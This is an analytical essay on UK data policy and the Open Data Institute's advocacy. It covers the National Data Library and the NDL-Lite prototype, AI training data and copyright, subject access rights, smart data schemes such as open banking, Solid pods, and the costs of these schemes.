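Labour's 2024 manifesto promised a National Data Library that would bring together existing research programmes and help deliver public services, but it did not explain what the library would be. *The ODI's input to the AI Action Plan* urged the government to make the library AI-ready from the start.

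A later response also suggested ways to develop AI when holders can't release their data. Developers can run early experiments on synthetic data, which are artificial records that resemble the real ones. They can also use federated learning, which trains a model on data in several places without pooling it. The ODI also called for new open standards on provenance, documentation and assurance, maintained by "trusted, neutral conveners", a role for which the ODI itself would be an obvious candidate.

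The ODI already had some evidence that AI models made little use of official statistics. Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages that AI developers use for training, had collected 13,556 pages from data.gov.uk, the government's open data site, by April 2024. But when the ODI put 195 test queries to AI models, they correctly referenced the site's statistics in only five. The ODI blamed the way the data was published, but part of the reason may simply be that data.gov.uk is largely a directory of links to files held elsewhere, so a program that copies its pages can miss the numbers. The test is also less relevant to today's AI agents, which can look up a figure instead of relying on their training.

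The ODI built a small version of the National Data Library, called NDL-Lite, and had AI agents use it. The ODI's *Prototyping an AI-ready National Data Library* says the team had limited resources and used mostly open-source tools. They took open data from six government sources: GOV.UK, Hansard (the record of parliamentary debates), legislation.gov.uk, data.gov.uk, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) and the environment department, Defra. The software put dates into one format, standardised the field names, removed duplicates and personal information, and labelled records by theme. The ODI published NDL-Lite and its code.

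The published NDL-Lite collection has 160,130 records, of which 75,897 come from Hansard and 60,406 from GOV.UK. Only 17,618, or about 11%, are structured data such as tables. *UK public data 'not yet usable' for AI* (Horton, 2026) describes the collection as more than 100,000 public datasets, but "files" would be more accurate. NDL-Lite is mostly official prose, which language models already handle well, so its hardest test is in the structured data.

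In *Why AI agents are ignoring government data*, the ODI's research director, Simperl, describes how an agent combined official data on electric vehicle chargers with Hansard debates and, in under a minute, wrote a short report on business opportunities in rural charging. ONS figures also worked well because their titles were clear and their tables were clean and consistent.

Official crime data was hard to find and use. A search for crime statistics brought up datasets that looked relevant, but many were individual councils' releases that could not be combined or compared. An important Home Office dataset on data.gov.uk had not been updated since 2018. A newer version existed, but the team couldn't get it through the ONS's API. Horton adds that it was also difficult to follow recorded crimes through to charges or convictions. When official data was too hard to use, the agents used news articles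 and commercial databases instead.

These are individual searches, and Simperl's article gives no count of how often agents succeeded or gave up. Still, the crime example is convincing because the fault is ordinary, and a human analyst would have had the same trouble with a file from 2018. The agents managed with the ONS datasets even though these had no attached metadata. If a department can make only one improvement, clear titles and consistent tables may be more useful than an elaborate machine-readable description.

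The ODI concluded that starting a data library is easy and that the government should repair its datasets before adding them to one. Both conclusions seem right for open data. But the ODI's prototype, NDL-Lite, can't show how hard it would be to persuade departments to release data, because everything in it was already public. Much of the data that researchers want most, such as linked health, tax and school records, is not public.

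### Where the government's library stands

In January 2026 the government said that the library was backed by over £100 million and that it had considered reports from the ODI, among others. It also launched five trial projects, on energy bills, people with long-term health conditions, social care, legal guidance and weather data. For the legal project, the Government Digital Service's *Data maturity* (2026) explains that officials and the National Archives did not start by building a chatbot for legislation and case law because the largest AI companies were already working on that with far more money. The officials instead assessed the Archives' data and identified further work on Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside databases, an approach very close to the ODI's advice.

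The National Data Library is data.gov.uk under a new name. In March, Data in government admitted in *What's changing on data.gov.uk and why* (2026) that the site had suffered from underinvestment, particularly since 2017, and that more than a quarter of its links were broken. The government relaunched it in June, as Global Government Forum reported in *UK launches National Data Library with early years kickstarter project* (2026). In an interview with O'Malley in *We finally (sort of) know what the National Data Library is*, the digital minister, Ian Murray, called the library "the top skin for what we've already got".

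By October the team had published over 70 curated pages on widely used datasets and removed more than 60,000 broken links, according to the National Data Library (2026) roadmap. Removing a broken link doesn't restore access to the data. The team is now rebuilding the search and the system that gathers dataset descriptions from publishers, and it plans to make APIs easier to find. In the long term it aims to add AI features and data beyond open data, but it has not committed to either. "Mandating data publication or standards across government" is out of scope.

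That last exclusion is the biggest gap between the library and what the ODI wanted. When O'Malley asked whether the library could put pressure on departments, Murray said it was "more carrot than stick", since better data would save them money. O'Malley thinks this is a missed opportunity. In the early 2010s the Government Digital Service could block other departments' digital spending, and he credits that power for the success of GOV.UK. The algorithm reporting standard supports his view, because departments complied poorly until ministers tied it to budgets.

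Forcing departments to meet technical standards for AI also has drawbacks. The standards change quickly, and a department may spend money on files that nobody uses. Ministers could avoid most of these problems with a narrower rule that requires clear titles, current data and a working link for the few hundred datasets in greatest demand, and leave the rest to guidance.

### Copyright and training data

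AI developers can already collect books, songs and pictures from the web, so the dispute over creative work is usually about permission rather than the condition of the files. According to Faegre Drinker's *Copyright and AI in the UK*, copying protected work to train AI without a licence infringes UK copyright unless a statutory exception applies. The existing exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, covers only non-commercial research.

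Ministers have twice tried to widen the copyright exception for text and data mining. They consulted from October 2021 to January 2022 and then announced an exception for all purposes, as described in Wolters Kluwer's *The UK government moves forward with a text and data mining exception*. They later dropped the plan. In December 2024 they consulted again, preferring a broad exception that copyright owners could opt out of.

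A cross-party group in the Lords tried to amend the DUA Bill to make developers disclose the copyrighted works they used to train generative AI. Sir Elton John and Sir Paul McCartney supported the amendment. The rationale was that a songwriter can't demand payment or sue without knowing that a company copied the song. The government replied that the issue was too complex to settle through late amendments while a consultation was in progress. The Lords eventually accepted the promise of a report on AI and copyright, which would also cover enforcement and models trained abroad, and developers got no new disclosure duty.

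The ODI's June 2025 post on the Act recounts this dispute without taking a side. Its reply to the first consultation, *The ODI responds to the UK Government's consultation on proposed reforms*, gives its views more clearly. The ODI welcomed the aim of making more data available for AI but called the proposals a "missed opportunity", because availability was only part of what AI needed. It did not oppose a wider mining exception or campaign for one. It asked that organisations in many sectors be able to benefit from any relaxation, and that the law not hold back open models, which outsiders can examine. It also wanted support for data institutions, which look after data on others' behalf and could give developers a wider range of material under proper governance.

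Later the ODI moved closer to the creators' position. It proposed updating intellectual property law so that AI models are trained fairly in *Policy intervention 2*, and called for more transparency about training data in a separate post. The Lords' amendment would have delivered some of that transparency. Yet the ODI's *Consultation responses* page lists no reply to the 2024–25 copyright consultation, and its evidence to the Commons committee on the Bill did not mention copyright. The ODI tells public bodies to document where their data comes from, and could easily have asked AI companies to do the same.

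The UK government published its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on 18 March, nine months after the Act. In it, ministers dropped their preference for the exception with an opt-out, which Faegre Drinker attributes to overwhelming opposition. The old law remains in place, so developers still need a licence or an exception, and copyright owners still have to find out for themselves whose models contain their work.

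## People's access to their own data, and smart data schemes

People can have as much trouble getting data about themselves as researchers do. UK law gives them three ways to get or share this data. They can make a subject access request for a copy of the data an organisation holds about them. The right to data portability lets them take some of that data to another service. In a smart data scheme, the firm sends the data to an authorised third party on their behalf.

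### One household's electricity

Suppose a woman lets a room in her house to a lodger, and her smart meter records their electricity use every half hour, or 17,520 times a year. She suspects she is on the wrong tariff.

An energy customer can make a subject access request, and her supplier normally has a month to reply. It must send her the readings and bills along with anything else it holds about her, such as call recordings and an employee's notes on a late payment. This helps her find out what the supplier knows, but it is a poor way to choose a tariff because the readings may arrive as a PDF and she has to ask again to get newer ones.

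The right to data portability lets her ask for the readings in a format a computer can process, such as a spreadsheet. It covers data she provided, including what her meter recorded, but not the supplier's own conclusions about her, such as a credit score. She can ask the supplier to send the file straight to a comparison site, but the supplier only has to do so where technically feasible, and the site may not be able to read the file.

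Midata, a voluntary programme, let customers download their past data as spreadsheet files and use them to find a better deal. According to the Open Data Institute's *Smart Data Challenge Prize 1*, hardly anyone did, because most people don't want to download a spreadsheet, interpret it and upload it elsewhere.

A smart data scheme would do that work for her. She would open an authorised comparison app, prove to her supplier that she is the customer, and choose what to share and for how long. The supplier's system would then send her readings and tariff to the app, and keep sending updates until her permission expired or she withdrew it. She can't do this yet. The government's strategy, *Smart Data 2035* (Department for Business and Trade, 2026), set out plans to consult on an energy scheme during 2026 and make the regulations in 2027 or 2028.

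### Refusals and searches

An organisation can refuse a subject access request, or charge for it, if the request is "manifestly unfounded or excessive". The No. 2 Bill would have let organisations refuse requests that were "vexatious or excessive", an easier test to meet. In its 2023 response, the ODI argued that this would limit people's rights for almost no gain. It cited the campaign group Connected by Data, whose analysis of the government's impact assessment put the saving for a small or medium-sized firm at about £59 a year.

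A saving of £59 a year is less than £5 a month, which makes the change look pointless for a typical firm. But many small firms rarely receive a request, so the typical saving is a poor guide to what the change is worth to firms that face a demanding one. An employer could save far more than £59 by refusing a former manager's request for every email that mentions the manager.

The ODI also argued that firms with well-kept records can answer requests cheaply, and that they need the same records to share data with other businesses. This is true of an energy supplier's billing system but less true of emails, because someone has to read them and remove other people's details.

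The ODI's best argument was that data access requests can reveal what information organisations hold about people. A request from the campaign group defenddigitalme helped expose the Department for Education's records of students' religion. An organisation with something to hide has a motive to call such a request vexatious.

The DUA Act kept the old test for refusing requests, as the ODI had wanted. Section 78, *Searches in response to data subjects’ requests*, instead entitles people only to what an organisation can find through "a reasonable and proportionate search". The section took effect on the day the Act passed.

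The ODI had warned MPs in February 2025 that organisations might abuse this wording to avoid giving a meaningful answer. It asked the government to define a reasonable search, in guidance or in regulations. The law firm Mills & Reeve thinks little has changed, because the ICO's guidance already excused organisations from unreasonable searches, and it expects people and organisations to keep disagreeing about what is reasonable. Under the ICO's guidance, an organisation has to justify cutting a search short. The new wording doesn't include this requirement, so the guidance remains important to anyone whose request is only partly answered.

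The ODI also wanted the law to require open technical standards for these requests, so that every organisation would answer in a consistent, machine-readable form. The Act does not require this. A standard would work well for the woman's meter readings, which look much the same at every supplier, but it would help less with call recordings and employees' notes, which people in a dispute often want most.

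### Asking on behalf of others

A driver who gets their data from a delivery company learns only about their own deliveries. Worker Info Exchange, a grassroots workers' organisation, combines by hand the data that many drivers obtain through individual subject access requests. Workers can use the results in pay bargaining, in court or to investigate unfair treatment. The ODI found this kind of evidence about whole groups missing from the rules on automated decisions.

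Worker Info Exchange is a data intermediary, an organisation that stands between those who hold data and those who want to use it. In early 2023, the ODI proposed several changes to help such organisations:

- clearer rules on how people can delegate their data portability rights to an organisation they trust
- continuous access to data, where feasible, in place of one-off requests
- a legal definition and standards for intermediaries that let people take part in decisions about their data
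- possibly a public register of intermediaries

In its response to the No. 2 Bill that May, the ODI also proposed a certification scheme through which intermediaries could show that their practices were trustworthy.

Continuous access would help Worker Info Exchange most. Its figures start going out of date as soon as a company replies, and every update requires another round of requests. But a permanent feed costs a company more to run than an occasional reply, and the ODI accepted that the law shouldn't place unreasonable burdens on data holders. Certification would help a worker tell a genuine organisation from a data broker. It could also be expensive for a small group of volunteers, and it would bring business to the data assurance market, where the ODI works.

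None of these proposals became a general right or duty, but the DUA Act allows something similar in smart data schemes, where regulations can require firms to provide data continuously to an authorised organisation that the customer has chosen. The Department for Business and Trade counts these authorised third parties as a type of data intermediary. Drivers may not benefit, because the powers concern customers, and it is debatable whether a driver is a customer of the platform that gives them work. The government asked for evidence on intermediaries in 2025 and found that they faced multiple barriers, but it has not yet chosen a remedy.

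### From open banking to Part 1

Open banking is the model for smart data schemes. A customer who wants a budgeting app to see their spending approves this with their bank, which sends the transactions to the app through an API. Previously, many such apps used screen scraping, in which a program copies data from a website, often after logging in with the customer's password. Open banking had 7.7 million users in August 2023 and over 17 million in January 2026, according to the Department for Business and Trade.

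Unlike in Midata, the large banks had to take part, they followed common standards, and the customer only had to press a button.

Part 1 of the DUA Act lets ministers impose similar duties in other markets. It came into force on 20 August 2025 under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 1) Regulations 2025* (2025). Each scheme exists only once the business secretary, another secretary of state or the Treasury makes regulations that set out which firms must provide data, what they must provide, how they must send it and who may receive it.

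The regulations can cover two kinds of data. Customer data is about a particular customer, such as the woman's meter readings. Business data is about what a firm sells, including its prices and where its services are available. A useful comparison app needs both, because her readings don't include other suppliers' prices. Some schemes need only business data. Fuel Finder, for example, makes petrol stations' prices public without needing drivers' consent.

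### One authority or many interface bodies

The ODI says it helped bring about open banking, and it wanted Parliament to copy more of that model. In its February 2025 evidence, it asked for a central authority to develop and manage standards across all sectors. It also wanted early funding for independent bodies to run the schemes, a duty to follow international standards, and a way for people to receive their data themselves as well as send it to firms.

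The case for common standards across smart data schemes is strong. Suppose someone wants to know whether they can afford a heat pump. An app would need their electricity use, their bank balance and details of their house. If the energy scheme identifies the home by its meter number and the property scheme uses a different reference, the app's developers have to match the two. If each scheme also has its own security checks and consent forms, the user has to go through all of them. Every app developer faces the same work, and small firms may decide it isn't worth it.

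Under the Act's first part, *Access to customer data and business data*, regulations can give "interface bodies" the job of building, maintaining and setting standards for the connections through which data travels. Open banking's standards body does similar work. Ministers could try to give every scheme compatible standards, but the Act doesn't require this, nor does it require the bodies to follow international standards. In June 2025 the ODI was pleased that peers had discussed the need for unified standards and even for a central authority to "drive that", though Parliament did not create one.

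The March 2026 strategy set a target of at least five active schemes by 2030 and at least twenty by 2035. The Department for Business and Trade took a softer approach to interoperability, the ability of different systems to exchange and use data, than the ODI had asked for. It promised a guidebook by early 2027 covering scheme design, security and customer experience, which is also meant to make the data AI-ready. The department will consult later on which functions a central body should perform.

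The order of these steps is a problem. Ministers want regulations for open banking as soon as parliamentary time allows, and regulations for energy in 2027 or 2028. Under the strategy, a long-term plan for governance across sectors is expected only between 2027 and 2030. By then, banks and energy suppliers may have paid for systems that a central authority would then want changed. Waiting has some merit, since an authority set up today would be writing standards for markets whose needs nobody has worked out. But every scheme needs identity checks, consent and security, so the government could settle those first.

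The ODI's position has shifted. The strategy wasn't a formal consultation, and the ODI's *Consultation responses* page lists no reply to it, but in *Smart Data Challenge Prize 1* the ODI advised the department to be "an orchestrator, not the architect" and to leave detailed standards to those closest to the data. This is much closer to the government's approach than to the central authority the ODI favoured a year or so earlier. The two positions can be reconciled if the centre sets a few shared rules and each sector does the rest, but the ODI hasn't explained how it would now divide responsibility between them.

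The same post urged the department to start imposing schemes in finance, energy and property, where the ODI thought the uses were already clear, and to pay for pilots in harder sectors such as transport, water and telecoms. The government is close to this on finance and energy, but on property it planned only a call for evidence. The ODI also wanted early action on digital markets, where large platforms hold customers' data. On this, the government has got as far as publishing *Smart Data opportunities in digital markets* (2026), which analyses the replies to a call for evidence.

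The strategy commits a modest sum, at least £36 million over four years, to drive progress in nine sectors. That is about £1 million per sector per year, and some of it has to pay for work across all nine. In 2025 the ODI had already contrasted the £12 million set aside for other data-sharing infrastructure with the £2 billion going to computing power.

The ODI cited open banking as a precedent for early public funding that industry would later replace. The precedent doesn't quite fit, because the Competition and Markets Authority ordered the nine largest banks to pay for open banking's implementation body from the start. Public money would make a new body less dependent on the firms whose data it opens up, but taxpayers would cover a cost that energy suppliers and retailers may be able to afford.

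### Data returned to the customer, and Solid

The demand to give people their own data is the easiest to meet under the Act. According to the official notes on the Act, regulations can require firms to give data to customers as well as to their representatives. But the strategy mostly describes data going to authorised third parties, so ministers would have to choose to use the power to get data to customers themselves.

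The ODI wanted people to be able to pull their data into a digital wallet and reshare it as they chose. The failure of midata, which the ODI itself has described, is a warning for this plan. A person with 17,520 readings has little use for them unless the wallet includes a tool to analyse them.

One technology the ODI recommended for this was Solid, an open standard that Sir Tim Berners-Lee created. With Solid, people keep their data in personal online stores called pods and decide which apps can read it. The woman's supplier could write her readings to her pod, and she could let a comparison app read them for a month. She would have more control than she has today. However, someone would have to run the pod and keep it secure, and she couldn't take back data that an app had already copied.

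In its February 2025 evidence, the ODI told MPs that Solid could provide "a robust technical foundation for the Bill". The ODI describes itself in the submission as a non-profit working for an open and trustworthy data ecosystem, but doesn't mention that it stewards Solid or has a seat on the Smart Data Council, which advises ministers on these schemes.

The ODI disclosed both facts elsewhere, in its first comments on the Bill in October 2024 and in its response on the industrial strategy. But an MP who read only the evidence would have taken the passage on Solid as disinterested advice. Anyone can use Solid, which limits what the ODI stands to gain, but wider adoption would still raise the standing of a project it looks after. One more clause in the submission, disclosing both facts, would have dealt with the problem.

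The ODI's seat on the Council is less worrying. The UK government's *Smart Data Council* page lists the ODI's head of consultancy, Josh D'Addario, alongside people from NatWest, Open Banking Limited and techUK, so most members have some stake in the outcome. The ODI was also a delivery partner in the government's Smart Data Challenge Prize, a competition for new services. The Council will help shape the guidebook, and its members should declare any standards they maintain when it discusses which to recommend.

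### Digital identity and privacy signals

Smart data depends on firms knowing who is requesting the data. The DUA Act gives a legal basis to the government's rules for digital verification services, which confirm people's identity or facts about them online. Providers that want official recognition need independent certification and a place on a public register, and can then display a trust mark. The ODI wanted the Act to require alignment with international standards, but it only allows ministers to add this through the rules. The ODI also asked for "privacy signals", which would replace cookie pop-ups by letting people set their preferences once and have their devices send them to every website. Organisations would have to describe their use of data in a form that software could read. The Act does not create this system. A signal that refuses tracking would be easy to apply, but one that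 accepts it would be harder to reconcile with the rule that consent must be specific and informed.

### Cost, complexity and security

The government's modelling puts the net social value of smart data schemes in property, trade, retail and energy at £71.2 billion between 2028 and 2043. It puts their contribution to GDP at up to £9.6 billion a year by 2043, equivalent to 0.34% of 2024 GDP. Some of the estimated value comes from scaling up narrower studies. The estimate for property was £14.1 billion for a digital information service for homebuyers, and reached £28.7 billion only by extending that result to a whole scheme.

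The costs of smart data schemes come sooner than the benefits and fall on different people. The ODI accepts that large data holders will pay for much of the infrastructure in the short term, and that this caused friction in open banking. The law firm Slaughter and May points out that businesses will have new duties on top of existing digital regulation. The government hopes to offset this by automating some of the reports that businesses already have to file. It could best avoid waste by testing demand before imposing a scheme, because a supplier's costs are much the same whether a thousand customers use it or a million.

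The Challenge Prize was supposed to provide that sort of evidence. Ten finalists built prototypes with synthetic data. The winner, Moverly, designed a digital pack for homebuyers that would draw on land ownership records, council searches, energy certificates and buyers' finances. In the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Smart Data Challenge Prize* (2026), finalists reported that services become harder to expand when data comes in different formats and under different rules. The department didn't check the finalists' estimates of the benefits. The prize provided reasonable evidence that such services are feasible, but it couldn't show that customers would use them or that they would work with live data.

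Moverly's pack also shows why open banking may be hard to repeat. Banks hold similar data about similar accounts, and a handful of them serve most customers, whereas the information a homebuyer needs is scattered among hundreds of councils, public registers and private firms. Other countries offer no simple answer. The UK's digital regulators compared schemes led by regulators, markets and public infrastructure in DRCF's *Smart Data Frameworks* (2026), and found weaknesses in all three.

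Security is a reason both for and against smart data schemes. Sharing data through a secure API is safer than giving an app a password, and the strategy requires third parties to be accredited. But every firm that receives the woman's readings is another place criminals could steal them from, and half-hourly electricity use can reveal when a house is empty.

A customer's energy readings can also reveal when her lodger gets up, goes out and comes home, but as the customer, she alone decides whether to share them. This is an everyday example of the ODI's long-standing argument for group rights. Asking her for consent more often would not help the lodger. The energy regulations could protect them both by limiting what an app may do with the readings, for example by barring it from selling them on or using them to work out who is at home.
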